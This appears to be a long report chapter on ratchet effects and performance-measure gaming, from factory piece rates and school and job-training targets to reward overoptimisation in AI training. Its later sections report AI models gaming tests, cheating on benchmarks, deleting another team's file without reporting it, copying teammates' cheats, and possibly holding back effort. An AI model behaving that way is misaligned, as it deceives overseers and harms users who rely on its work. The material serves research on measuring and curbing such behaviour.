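| 3 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 50 | 53.3 |
| 5 | 60 | 66.7 |

A worker earns more in total by holding back if the job lasts more than three periods. Holding back may be worthwhile sooner, because the table doesn't account for slower work being less tiring. The factory gets 1.33 units an hour instead of 2, and pays 10 for each instead of 5. The original distortion also remains, because the worker still earns more on A (13.3 an hour) than on B (10 an hour).

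The worker also has to care enough about later pay. If the job has no fixed end and the worker values each period's pay at $\delta$ times that of the period before, holding back is better only if $\delta$ is above two-thirds. A worker who cares only about the current period has a $\delta$ of zero and always works at full speed.

In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) examine how far a more carefully designed rule can avoid these problems. A regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The project costs less if the firm is naturally efficient or if its manager makes an effort, and the regulator sees only the cost. If there were just one period, then under a common assumption about how efficiency is distributed, the regulator's best scheme would lead firms of different efficiency to choose different costs, which would reveal how efficient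 each firm is. Efficient firms would keep some profit.

With two periods, a firm that reveals its efficiency in the first makes no profit in the second, because the regulator uses the information to set terms that leave it none. Laffont and Tirole prove that, if efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-period scheme makes every type of firm reveal itself. They compare a firm with a neighbour that is less efficient by a small amount $h$. Imitating the neighbour moves the firm only slightly away from its best first-period choice, so the profit it loses is proportional to $h^2$. The profit it gains in the second period from being mistaken for the neighbour is proportional to $h$. Because $h^2$ shrinks faster than $h$ (when $h$ is 0.01, $h^2$ is 0.0001), the firm gains more than it loses by imitating a neighbour that is close enough.

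Freixas and colleagues allow only two levels of productivity, so a firm cannot imitate another whose productivity is only slightly different. A planner can then sometimes get the firm to reveal its level. Doing so may require a scheme that would be wasteful if there were only one period, and they expect the bonus for extra output to be higher than in that case.

### Remedies and what they cost

A promise never to revise the norm prevents the ratchet effect, because workers no longer have a reason to hold back. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator that could commit itself would offer the single-period scheme twice and ignore what it learned in the first period. In the two-job example, the worker who makes A would work at full speed and earn 20 an hour indefinitely. But the factory would be stuck with the outdated norm, and a worker free to choose between the jobs would keep neglecting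 B.

Such promises are also hard to make. Laffont and Tirole point out that one government cannot bind the next, and that the gaps in a contract leave one side free to use what the other has revealed. In *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes*, Gibbons (1987) proves that no pay scheme can stop the worker restricting output when the firm cannot observe the worker's effort, does not know everything the worker knows, and neither side can commit to future behaviour.

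Studies disagree about how competition affects the ratchet effect. Carmichael and Macleod (2000) argue that under competition, firms inevitably cut rates and workers hold back. They treat English cotton spinning and the American manufacturer Lincoln Electric as exceptions, and *When Piece Rates Work* attributes the restraint in Lancashire's mills to negotiated lists of fixed rates that the community enforced. Yet in the experiments reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), labour market competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. Competition may undermine an employer's promise not to cut rates but also let a fast worker go elsewhere, so neither result settles its general effect.

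A promise not to revise the norm can be temporary. *The new Soviet incentive model*, an earlier paper by Weitzman, examined a reform that set an enterprise's bonus terms for a five-year plan. Weitzman judged that the longer wait between good performance and harder targets made holding back considerably less attractive. The arithmetic of job A supports this. If the factory reviews the norm only after $k$ periods, holding back benefits the worker only in a job that lasts more than $3k$ periods. A five-period wait would therefore deter anyone who expected to leave within fifteen periods, but a norm that turned out to be wrong would stay in place for those five periods.

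The same reform tried to get honest forecasts, since enterprises also had a reason to understate what they could produce. Each enterprise chose its own target. In round numbers that fit the official guidelines, the bonus might rise by 10 for each unit added to the target and by 7 for each unit produced above it, and fall by 13 for each unit short. An enterprise with a tentative target of 80 that knows it can make 100 gains 200 if it declares 100, but only 170 if it declares 90 or 110. Declaring the true figure earns the largest bonus only if the declaration has no effect on the next plan, which Weitzman assumed to keep the analysis simple.

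Another remedy is to revise a norm only when the method changes. *Managers and the ratchet effect*, a teaching exercise, concludes that raising standards without technological change damages the firm. Under this rule, the factory may time job A again after installing a new machine, but never just because a worker is fast. This corrects the norm without punishing effort, provided the factory can tell a change in method from greater effort. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, lists new equipment among the occasions when the ratchet problem arises in capitalist firms. If the factory has to learn the right time by watching its workers, they can still slow down while it watches. The rule also does little to encourage workers to share improvements they invent. Carmichael and Macleod describe workers keeping good ideas to themselves when they expect a lower rate in return.

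The factory can set a worker's norm from other people's times instead of the worker's own record. If everyone else makes A in 30 minutes, a worker who slows to 45 still gets the 30-minute norm and earns only 6.7 an hour. This works only if the others don't hold back too. The teaching exercise describes workers who informally agree on a pace, explain it to newcomers, and use ostracism or occasionally violence to punish those who exceed it.

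### What carries over to trained models

An agent can misdirect its effort without foresight if rewarded behaviour becomes more common, as it does in reinforcement learning. Developers of a coding assistant can reward passing tests much more easily than they can reward clear code. If clear code is also more likely to pass, the tasks are complements and the reward improves both. But training favours special cases if writing one for each test is the easiest way to pass, whether or not the model has anything resembling a dislike of work.

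The argument for weaker incentives also has a counterpart in AI training. A starting model usually writes fairly clear code before it is rewarded for passing tests, much as a teacher may encourage curiosity without a bonus. A penalty for moving away from that model limits how much of this clarity the new reward can displace. The worker's aversion to risk has no obvious equivalent, but the theory doesn't need it. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer has the same reason to weaken incentives when an agent wastes effort manipulating the measurement, which is closer to reward hacking.

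The two-job example applies less well to AI training. The worker chooses between A and B, whereas developers normally choose a policy's tasks, and the training algorithm determines how much each task changes the model. In group-relative training, a task that every attempt solves has no further effect, so a high reward does not keep drawing effort to it. A policy does face a choice like the worker's when one long task has many separately scored parts. If easy and hard parts carry the same points, a policy with limited time or space may do better by concentrating on the easy ones. Developers can correct this more cheaply than the factory can, because raising the reward for the hard parts does not cost them wages.

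The ratchet effect would also require the policy to expect a revision, give weight to what happens after it, and be able to do worse on purpose. Ordinary training does not encourage this, because only the reward for the current attempt counts, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of zero. An attempt in which the policy holds back scores lower than the others, so training makes it less probable.

People often fail to look ahead even when they have good reason to. In *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) found that warehouse workers hardly slowed down when working fast would lead to harder targets. They attributed this largely to a pay scheme that obscured the connection.

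A language model could still acquire the necessary foresight from sources other than the reward, such as text about how developers train these systems. In some experiments, models that had information about their training reasoned about how their answers would affect later training, and answered differently as a result. This suggests that models can have this foresight in some circumstances, but it isn't evidence that they hold back in ordinary training to keep their tasks easy. If a model did hold back, the algorithm would correct it only when some attempts scored higher than others, so a policy that held back equally in every attempt would get identical scores and no correction.

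A promise not to revise the reward has no benefit if the policy doesn't anticipate revisions, and developers can then revise the reward as often as the evidence warrants. If a policy did anticipate revisions, developers could use other models' results to judge how difficult its tasks are, but copies of the same model might all hold back effort in the same way.

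## Field studies of output norms and targets in factories, schools and public programmes

Economic models predict that people will neglect what a norm leaves out, and hold back if they expect good results to bring a harder norm. Researchers have looked for both responses in workplaces, schools and public agencies. They could rarely observe the true objective, so their studies give more evidence of how people changed their behaviour than of how much harm the change did.

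### Good jobs and bad jobs in a machine shop

The sociologist Donald Roy recorded his own output while working as a drill operator in an American machine shop for most of a year in 1944 and 1945. He described the results in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). The shop timed each job and set a price per piece, but guaranteed 85 cents an hour to anyone whose piecework earned less.

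Workers called jobs with generous prices "gravy" and jobs with low prices "stinkers". On gravy jobs they stopped at about $1.25 an hour, because they expected the firm to retime any job that paid much more. If a job could pay $2 an hour at full speed, a worker would earn the day's $10 in five hours and idle for the other three. Roy called this quota restriction. A stinker might pay only 80 cents an hour at full speed, so the worker would get the guaranteed 85 cents with or without the effort. Workers did these jobs slowly, though not so slowly that they risked dismissal, and Roy called this goldbricking.

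Roy was doing both within a month of joining. He estimated that the two practices together held the shop to about half of its potential output. His estimate covers only one shop and depends on his own judgement of how fast people could have worked.

Only quota restriction required workers to look ahead, so a promise never to retime a job would have removed the reason for it. Goldbricking would have continued, because a stinker paid the same however much a worker produced. The ceiling also hid pricing errors. Workers earned about $1.25 an hour on all gravy jobs, even though some were priced much more generously than others, so managers could not have found the worst timings by looking at earnings.

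*Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining*, an account of American industry, attributes much of incentive pay's bad reputation to past rate cutting and speed-ups, which gave workers reason for their suspicion. It also describes plants where incentive pay operated under well-established union agreements, so workers did not object to it everywhere.

### Soviet piece rates before and after 1956

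About 75% of Soviet workers were on piece rates in 1956. Each earned a basic wage for meeting a personal quota, and the price per piece rose as output went further above the quota. The government had introduced this system in 1928 and had changed it little since.

Many quotas were far too low by the 1950s, and in engineering bonuses commonly doubled a worker's basic pay. The authorities had reduced quotas during the Second World War so that new workers could meet them. Factory managers were best placed to correct the low quotas, but they kept them low on purpose because they needed to attract workers to meet the factory's own targets.

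The number of separate norms made the system expensive to run. The historian Donald Filtzer describes a machinist in the 1930s who completed 1,424 pieces of work in a month across 484 tasks, each with its own price. Working out his pay of 1,389 roubles took 2,885 documents and cost the factory 309 roubles.

The wage reform of 1956–1962 raised quotas, by 65% in engineering, and increased basic wages for the lowest-paid jobs. It replaced most of the rising piece rates with a single bonus for beating the quota, and capped the bonuses that still grew with output. Ministries cut the number of wage scales so that managers could move people between tasks without changing their pay. Some workers, such as equipment maintenance and repair workers, moved to hourly pay, mostly for safety reasons. Because the reform corrected the norms and weakened the incentives attached to them at the same time, it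 is hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

Average output fell from 169% of quota before the reform to 120% in October 1963. A 41% rise in quotas would produce this drop even if workers' output were unchanged, so the figure shows that quotas became tighter but does not measure effort. In Russia, the largest Soviet republic, productivity rose by about 20% between 1959 and 1962 while wages rose by 7%, but it is not known how either would have changed without the reform.

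Several distortions remained after the reform. Coal-mine managers went on adjusting quotas and rates to protect their workers' wages. Engineering managers ignored the new pay scales when they could not fill a job, and offered trainees so much that some people moved from one training post to the next. The reform gave machine-tool operators a low grade, and one factory left about 30 machine tools idle because nobody would take the work. In the clearest example of effort drifting towards easy tasks in the Soviet evidence, bonuses encouraged factories to keep making familiar products because targets for those were much easier to beat than targets for new ones.

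Filtzer traces the failure to problems that no quota could fix. Materials arrived late and varied in quality, so factories rushed to finish the month's work once they had supplies, and managers had to offer extra pay to persuade people to do it. A uniform wage rule removed the discretion over pay that kept production going, so managers worked around it.

### Pass marks and growth targets in schools

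Some American school systems count the pupils who reach a pass mark, so a school gets no credit for raising a pupil from a very low score to a low one. If three pupils score 20, 48 and 90 and the pass mark is 50, an hour of help that raises a score by five points increases the count only if it goes to the second pupil.

In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied test scores in Chicago under two accountability reforms, the city's own in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act in 2002. They compared pupils who sat the tests under each reform with pupils who had similar earlier scores but sat the tests before it. Reading and mathematics scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils scored no higher than similar pupils had before, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed.

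Neal and Schanzenbach used test scores, not classroom observation, to infer where teachers had put their effort. Studies elsewhere differ on which pupils gain, partly because some pass marks are harder to reach than others. If the position of the pass mark determines who gets attention, teachers will focus on different pupils as a school improves, even if the mark stays fixed. Pupils who were once near the mark will pass comfortably, and weaker pupils will now be near it.

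A growth target avoids this problem by comparing pupils' scores with their own earlier ones, so progress counts at every level. But higher scores this year also raise next year's target, a weakness Macartney (2015) measured in North Carolina in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*. From the 1996–97 school year, the state paid a bonus to the principal and all the teachers of any school that met its target. In Macartney's model, the target for a year group is $\alpha$ times the score the same pupils achieved a year earlier, and a pupil keeps a fraction $\gamma$ of earlier learning. An extra point this year raises next year's target by $\alpha$ and next year's score by $\gamma$, so the school's score relative to its target falls by $\alpha-\gamma$ next year. If $\alpha=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.7$, ten extra points this year would put the school two points further behind its target next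 year.

A school has to meet the higher targets only if it still has the pupils. A K-5 school passes its pupils and their higher targets on to another school after grade five, while a K-8 school keeps them until grade eight. The ratchet effect should therefore lead K-8 schools to hold back more effort than K-5 schools in grade five. This difference should be larger in grade five than in grade four, because grade-four pupils at a K-5 school still have a year left there.

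Comparing the schools directly would have mixed this effect with other differences, such as how much parents help. Macartney therefore measured how the score gap between the two kinds of school changed after the reform, and compared the change in grade five with the change in grade four. Grade-five scores in K-5 schools were 4.7% to 5.9% of a standard deviation higher than the comparison with K-8 schools would otherwise predict. Against schools ending at grade six, the difference was 3.9% to 5.6%. For comparison, studies attribute 8% to 15% of a standard deviation in scores to teachers.

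Principals could also have produced this pattern by moving their better teachers between grades. Macartney found some such moves, but attributes more than half of the effect to effort. The result depends on nothing else having changed differently by both grade and type of school. Macartney checked several other possible explanations, including later reforms and families choosing different schools, and rejected them.

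Researchers can test the ratchet effect more directly in a laboratory, where they know how productive each participant is. In the experiments by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, participants playing workers held back substantially when there was no competition for labour. These participants knew the rules of their short game, and a North Carolina principal could work out next year's target fairly easily. The warehouse workers that Abeler and colleagues studied had an obscure pay scheme, which was harder to predict. Together, these results suggest that people hold back when they understand how the norm will change.

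### Twenty years of job-training targets

The longest record of targets being revised comes from a US job-training programme for poor people. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) follows the programme's targets from the early 1980s to the early 2000s. More than 620 local training centres ran the programme, and those that beat their targets received modest additions to their budgets. The programme aimed to raise people's earnings over their working lives. To measure this, the government had to know what the same people would have earned without training. One experiment to estimate this covered only 16 centres, took seven years and cost over $21 million by one estimate.

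The Department of Labor counted how many clients had a job on the day the centre closed their case. It adjusted each centre's target for the local economy and the kind of clients the centre served. Centres chose the closing date, and under the programme's predecessor some had kept cases open for two or three years after last seeing the client. The department therefore required centres to close a case once the client had gone 90 days without training.

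Centres then learned to choose when to close cases within the 90 days. They tended to close the cases of people with jobs immediately and keep those of unemployed people open until they found work or the time ran out. Courty and Marschke calculate that reported employment rates would have been 20% lower on average if centres had closed every case on the last day of training.

Centres had another choice at the end of the financial year, because each year's count started from zero. Suppose a centre has a target of 64%, has closed 100 cases, and still has eight unemployed clients enrolled.

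| Clients with jobs among the 100 | Rate if the eight cases stay open | Rate if the centre closes them | Better choice for the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75% | 69% | Close them now |
| 66 | 66% | 61% | Wait until next year |
| 50 | 50% | 46% | Close them now |

The first centre can absorb the failures, and the third has already missed its target, so both do best to start the new year without them. Real centres followed this pattern, which is hard to explain as a way of helping clients, since a person's need for training does not depend on the centre's score in June.

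In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Courty and Marschke conclude that such manipulation also harmed the programme's real goal. The centres that manipulated dates the most produced the smallest earnings gains per client. Courty and Marschke take this as a sign that managing the dates took staff time away from training. Because this is a comparison between centres, there is some doubt about how much of the difference the manipulation caused.

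In 1990 the department moved the measurement to the three months after a case closed. It also dropped a measure of cost per client placed in a job, which officials had concluded discouraged longer training. Budgets were fixed, so a centre could lower that cost only by placing more people. Courty and Marschke then surveyed 16 centres about the new rule. Of the 11 administrators who answered the relevant questions, nine said that staff now kept track of clients until the three months ended. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and some pressed employers to keep people on. All of them stopped offering help with finding work after the third month. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs, but much of the attention had moved from the day a case closed to the end of the three months.

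A further revision in 2000 extended the period to six months, surveyed clients and employers, and compared earnings before and after training. The comparison was meant to discourage cream-skimming, or enrolling people who would do well anyway. But it was also known to be flawed, because people often enter training just after their earnings have dropped, so their earnings would tend to recover even if the training were worthless.

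Courty and Marschke interpret the sequence as trial and error, in which officials learned from each round of manipulation. They acknowledge that politics could also explain the changes, and note that companies selling classroom training had lobbied against the cost measure. The learning was slow, with about a decade between the main revisions. To make manipulation harder, they suggest measuring employment on a random date within a long period, because a centre that doesn't know the date has to keep people in work throughout.

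Another repair changed the incentive to enrol particular groups. Courty, Kim and Marschke found in *Curbing Creamskimming* that when the scheme made a group more rewarding to serve, caseworkers enrolled more people from it, including some with weaker prospects. This reduced cream-skimming between groups, but caseworkers could still choose the easier clients within each one.

Studies differ on how much damage such behaviour does. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, reviewed the American evidence and found that targets mostly failed to increase the average benefit of training but did lead to cream-skimming and strategic reporting. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied employment programmes whose providers moved from partly to fully performance-based pay. They also found cream-skimming and other gaming, but it had little effect on outcomes. Full performance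 pay seemed to get more of the readily employable people into work, without making their jobs last longer.

### The performance paradox

Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued in *The Performance Paradox* (1994) that performance measures tend to run down, meaning that they gradually stop separating good performance from bad. This can happen because people get better at what the measure rewards until nearly everyone does well, because people learn to raise the number without doing better, because an organisation replaces its weak performers, or because it suppresses the differences that remain. Organisations then look for new measures that still show differences.

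Improvement and replacement make a measure less informative, whereas manipulation makes it less valid even if the scores still vary widely, so the right response depends on the cause. A harder standard can restore differences in scores among people who have all improved, but it will not stop a training centre from choosing a convenient date.

In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke provide the best evidence here for a loss of validity. They reasoned that if people manipulate a measure, its correlation with the organisation's true goal should fall once it starts to count towards rewards, and data from a public organisation fitted this prediction. A high correlation beforehand is therefore a poor guarantee of how the measure will perform afterwards. In their 2003 history of the training targets, they argue that the only way to identify a good measure is to try it out.

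A fall when a measure is activated doesn't establish the slower decline that Meyer and Gupta describe. To show that decline, researchers would have to measure the true goal repeatedly over several years, which they seldom do because such measurement is expensive, as the training experiment showed. A measure can also be poor without having declined. Other researchers found that the programme's measures, especially the early ones, correlated weakly with the effect of training on earnings. Decline also isn't inevitable if somebody revises the measures. Courty and Marschke regard the later training targets as improvements and suggest that a measurement system may need time to work, although nobody had yet studied the effects of the changes made in 2000.

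The loss can also differ between industries, which an average across all of them would hide. After the Soviet reform, only 5.1% of workers in iron and steel failed to exceed their quota, compared with 31.4% in coal mining. Exceeding the quota was therefore very weak evidence of a steelworker's performance and somewhat stronger evidence of a miner's.

### From people to trained models

Much of this behaviour depended on people anticipating a revision, bargaining over it or resenting it. Machine-shop workers protected their prices, Soviet managers protected their staff, and companies lobbied over the cost measure. A policy in training need not do any of these things. The loss of half a shop's output, or of 5% of a standard deviation in test scores, is therefore no guide to how much an AI developer would lose by revising a reward.

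Other distortions came from the shape of the reward and could arise without foresight. If a coding assistant can choose when the grader records its test results, and the tests sometimes pass by luck, attempts that wait for a lucky pass will score higher. Training will then make waiting more common, much as centres waited for clients to find jobs. A minimum score for every attempt at a hard task would act like the guarantee in Roy's shop, because a slightly better attempt would get no extra reward. Choosing the grader's checks at random would work like the remedy of a random date, because an assistant that cannot tell which checks will run does best by passing all of them.

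AI developers face a difficulty similar to that of the officials, who designed measures from a distance while the centres learned from daily experience what would raise them. A model in training makes far more attempts than its developers can foresee, and it may find a flaw in the reward by chance. But developers can inspect those attempts directly, whereas the Department of Labor had to rely on audits and on research published years later. Developers can also train two copies of a model from the same starting point and revise the reward for only one, a comparison no factory could make with its workers.

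## Experiments on fixed rewards and more capable models

Several research groups have kept a reward fixed and trained models of different ability on it. They could measure the true objective because they used simulators, or a large model in place of human judges. Commercial language models are harder to study this way because their developers rarely publish the rewards, so researchers instead give many finished models the same tasks and count how often each one cheats.

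### Capability thresholds

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulators: highway traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, while others measured the wrong quantity. For each proxy, they trained policies of several sizes and scored them on both the proxy and the true reward. The largest policies had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

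In one traffic simulation, the policy drives a few cars that have to join a busy highway. The true objective includes short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small policies merge the cars, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger policies stop the cars before they merge. For example, if twenty highway cars travel at 24 metres per second while one car merges at 20, the average is 23.8. If that car stops and the others speed up to 26, the average rises to 24.8, even though the stopped car makes no progress.

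For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as policies grew larger. In four of those cases the fall was abrupt, because above a certain size the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Results from smaller policies were of little help in predicting this shift, so a developer who extrapolated from them would have expected the proxy reward to keep working. In most cases the proxy and the true reward also had a strong positive correlation, so such a correlation did not make a proxy safe.

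Greater capability sometimes improved the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger policies flew better and survived longer, so they passed more of the checkpoints that earn points.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in ways other than model size. When they gave a traffic policy finer control over acceleration, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed about the same, so someone watching only the training score would have missed the problem. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that under-penalised jerky movement increased the true reward at first and then reduced it.

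Pan and colleagues deliberately chose faulty proxies, so five in nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail. In the random worlds of Karwowski and colleagues, where nobody designed the errors, the true reward fell in only about a fifth of cases. The thresholds still give developers a reason to check a reward again before training a larger model on it. Pan and colleagues suggest comparing each new policy's behaviour with that of a trusted policy of moderate ability, and they released data for testing detectors that do this.

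### Overoptimisation curves

Measuring the same effect in language models takes many human judgements, which are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers for a small reward model's score, and used the gold model to check whether the answers were improving.

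They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest, without any further training. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

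The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how much early optimisation helps, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain; both vary by method. For best-of-$n$, the KL distance is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the curve is easy to calculate. The table below uses invented coefficients, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$.

| Answers to choose from ($n$) | Distance $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
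| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, the answer that the proxy scores highest out of 60,000 is worse on average than the one it scores highest out of 10. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results only up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

If the proxy's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Because it did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have had a different distribution, or that another variant of Goodhart's law also contributed.

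Larger reward models and more training data both gave better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

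This seems to conflict with the traffic results, where larger policies did more harm. Perhaps only the larger traffic policies found the strategy of stopping the cars, whereas both language models could already write the kinds of answer that misled the reward model. Gao and colleagues' result shows that a larger policy doesn't always exploit a fixed reward more. But they compared only two policy sizes, both small by current standards, so their result doesn't rule out thresholds in larger models.

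Later experiments also found overoptimisation in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length, a familiar bias in such training, did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known error from a proxy may not stop quality from falling.

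### What a limit on distance can do

The curves suggest using a KL penalty as a precaution, to keep the policy close to the starting model. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the training early would. It can therefore prevent the later part of the fall in gold score without making a poor reward more accurate.

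Distance is also an imperfect measure of how hard a policy has optimised a reward. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-$n$ sampling did for a similar gain, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially, while other changes add distance without affecting either score. If a coding assistant starts writing longer comments, for example, many of its words change but the software works as before. A single line that makes a faulty fix pass the tests may add much less distance.

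*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) relates the useful distance to the amount of training data. With $M$ for the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ for the KL distance the policy may move, performance grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The formula has a theoretical derivation, and it fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. While $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, letting the policy move further helps. Once $\log M$ is smaller, more distance brings no further gain unless developers collect more comparisons. The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the distance budget, so if 10,000 are just enough for one budget, making full use of twice that budget takes 10,000 squared, or 100 million.

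### Rewards tuned to one learner

A reward can also depend on the learning algorithm its designers tuned it for. In many tasks, the true measure is success or failure, which gives an agent little to learn from early in training. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way and adjust them until training goes well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

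Computational experiments showed that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with another. The same researchers also found signs of this overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards. A developer who changes the training algorithm may therefore need to re-examine the rewards even if the tasks and purpose stay the same.

The experts also tended to judge each action separately, although the algorithm maximises the total reward over a whole attempt. Suppose designers give a coding assistant 0.1 for each run of the tests and 1 for a working fix. Each reward seems reasonable on its own, but an assistant that runs the tests twenty times and fixes nothing earns 2, while one that runs them once and fixes the bug earns 1.1. If the first algorithm they use produces an assistant that never runs the tests more than a few times,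 the designers may not notice the fault until they change the algorithm.

### How often current models cheat

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described models from several developers exploiting flaws in METR's tests. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them, so misunderstanding what the user wanted could not explain the behaviour.

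*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured this more systematically with 13 models. Each model works in a closed computer environment on multi-step tasks, such as extracting records from a log or building a small prediction program. Each task can be solved honestly or through a shortcut, such as using information meant for the grader or skipping a required step. The instructions do not mention cheating or monitoring. A program checks the logs for shortcuts, independently of whether the final answer is correct. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms. A review of 50 unflagged runs found no missed cases.

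Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most useful comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, and V3 cheated in only 0.6% of cases. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports the explanation that reinforcement learning increases cheating, using a wider set of tasks that includes some outside programming. It found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased cheating and that every frontier model tested cheated in some cases.

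Thaman also tried removing the shortcuts, for example by putting the grader's files out of reach. The average rate of shortcut use fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms, and the models completed just as many tasks. Repairing a known flaw can therefore be very effective. The results for individual models are less certain, because each model did only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks.

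Gray Swan, an AI security company, covers newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). These are the rates published by early December 2026.

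| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts other behavior besides tampering with a score, so its rates are not comparable with Thaman's. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a file store shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Small differences between models mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

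How often a model cheats also depends on what it has seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents shared a record of their submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% still cheated.

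The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen an empty record. Testing agents alone may therefore miss much of how the same model behaves when developers deploy it in teams.

### Does capability raise or lower the rate?

In the traffic simulation, more capable models were more likely to cheat under a fixed reward. Gray Swan's results show that this does not always hold for commercial models, whose developers can change the training. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The companies may have repaired environments, penalised cheating or done both, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of these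 changes from those of greater ability to finish the tasks honestly.

In Thaman's benchmark, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while they can still find an honest solution. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* gives preliminary support for this. When GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro played chess and noughts and crosses against a computer, they cheated less if they had a workable alternative.

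*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests with impossible coding problems, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated less than any earlier Claude model but still cheated in 37.5% of cases. An instruction not to cheat reduced this to 20.0%.

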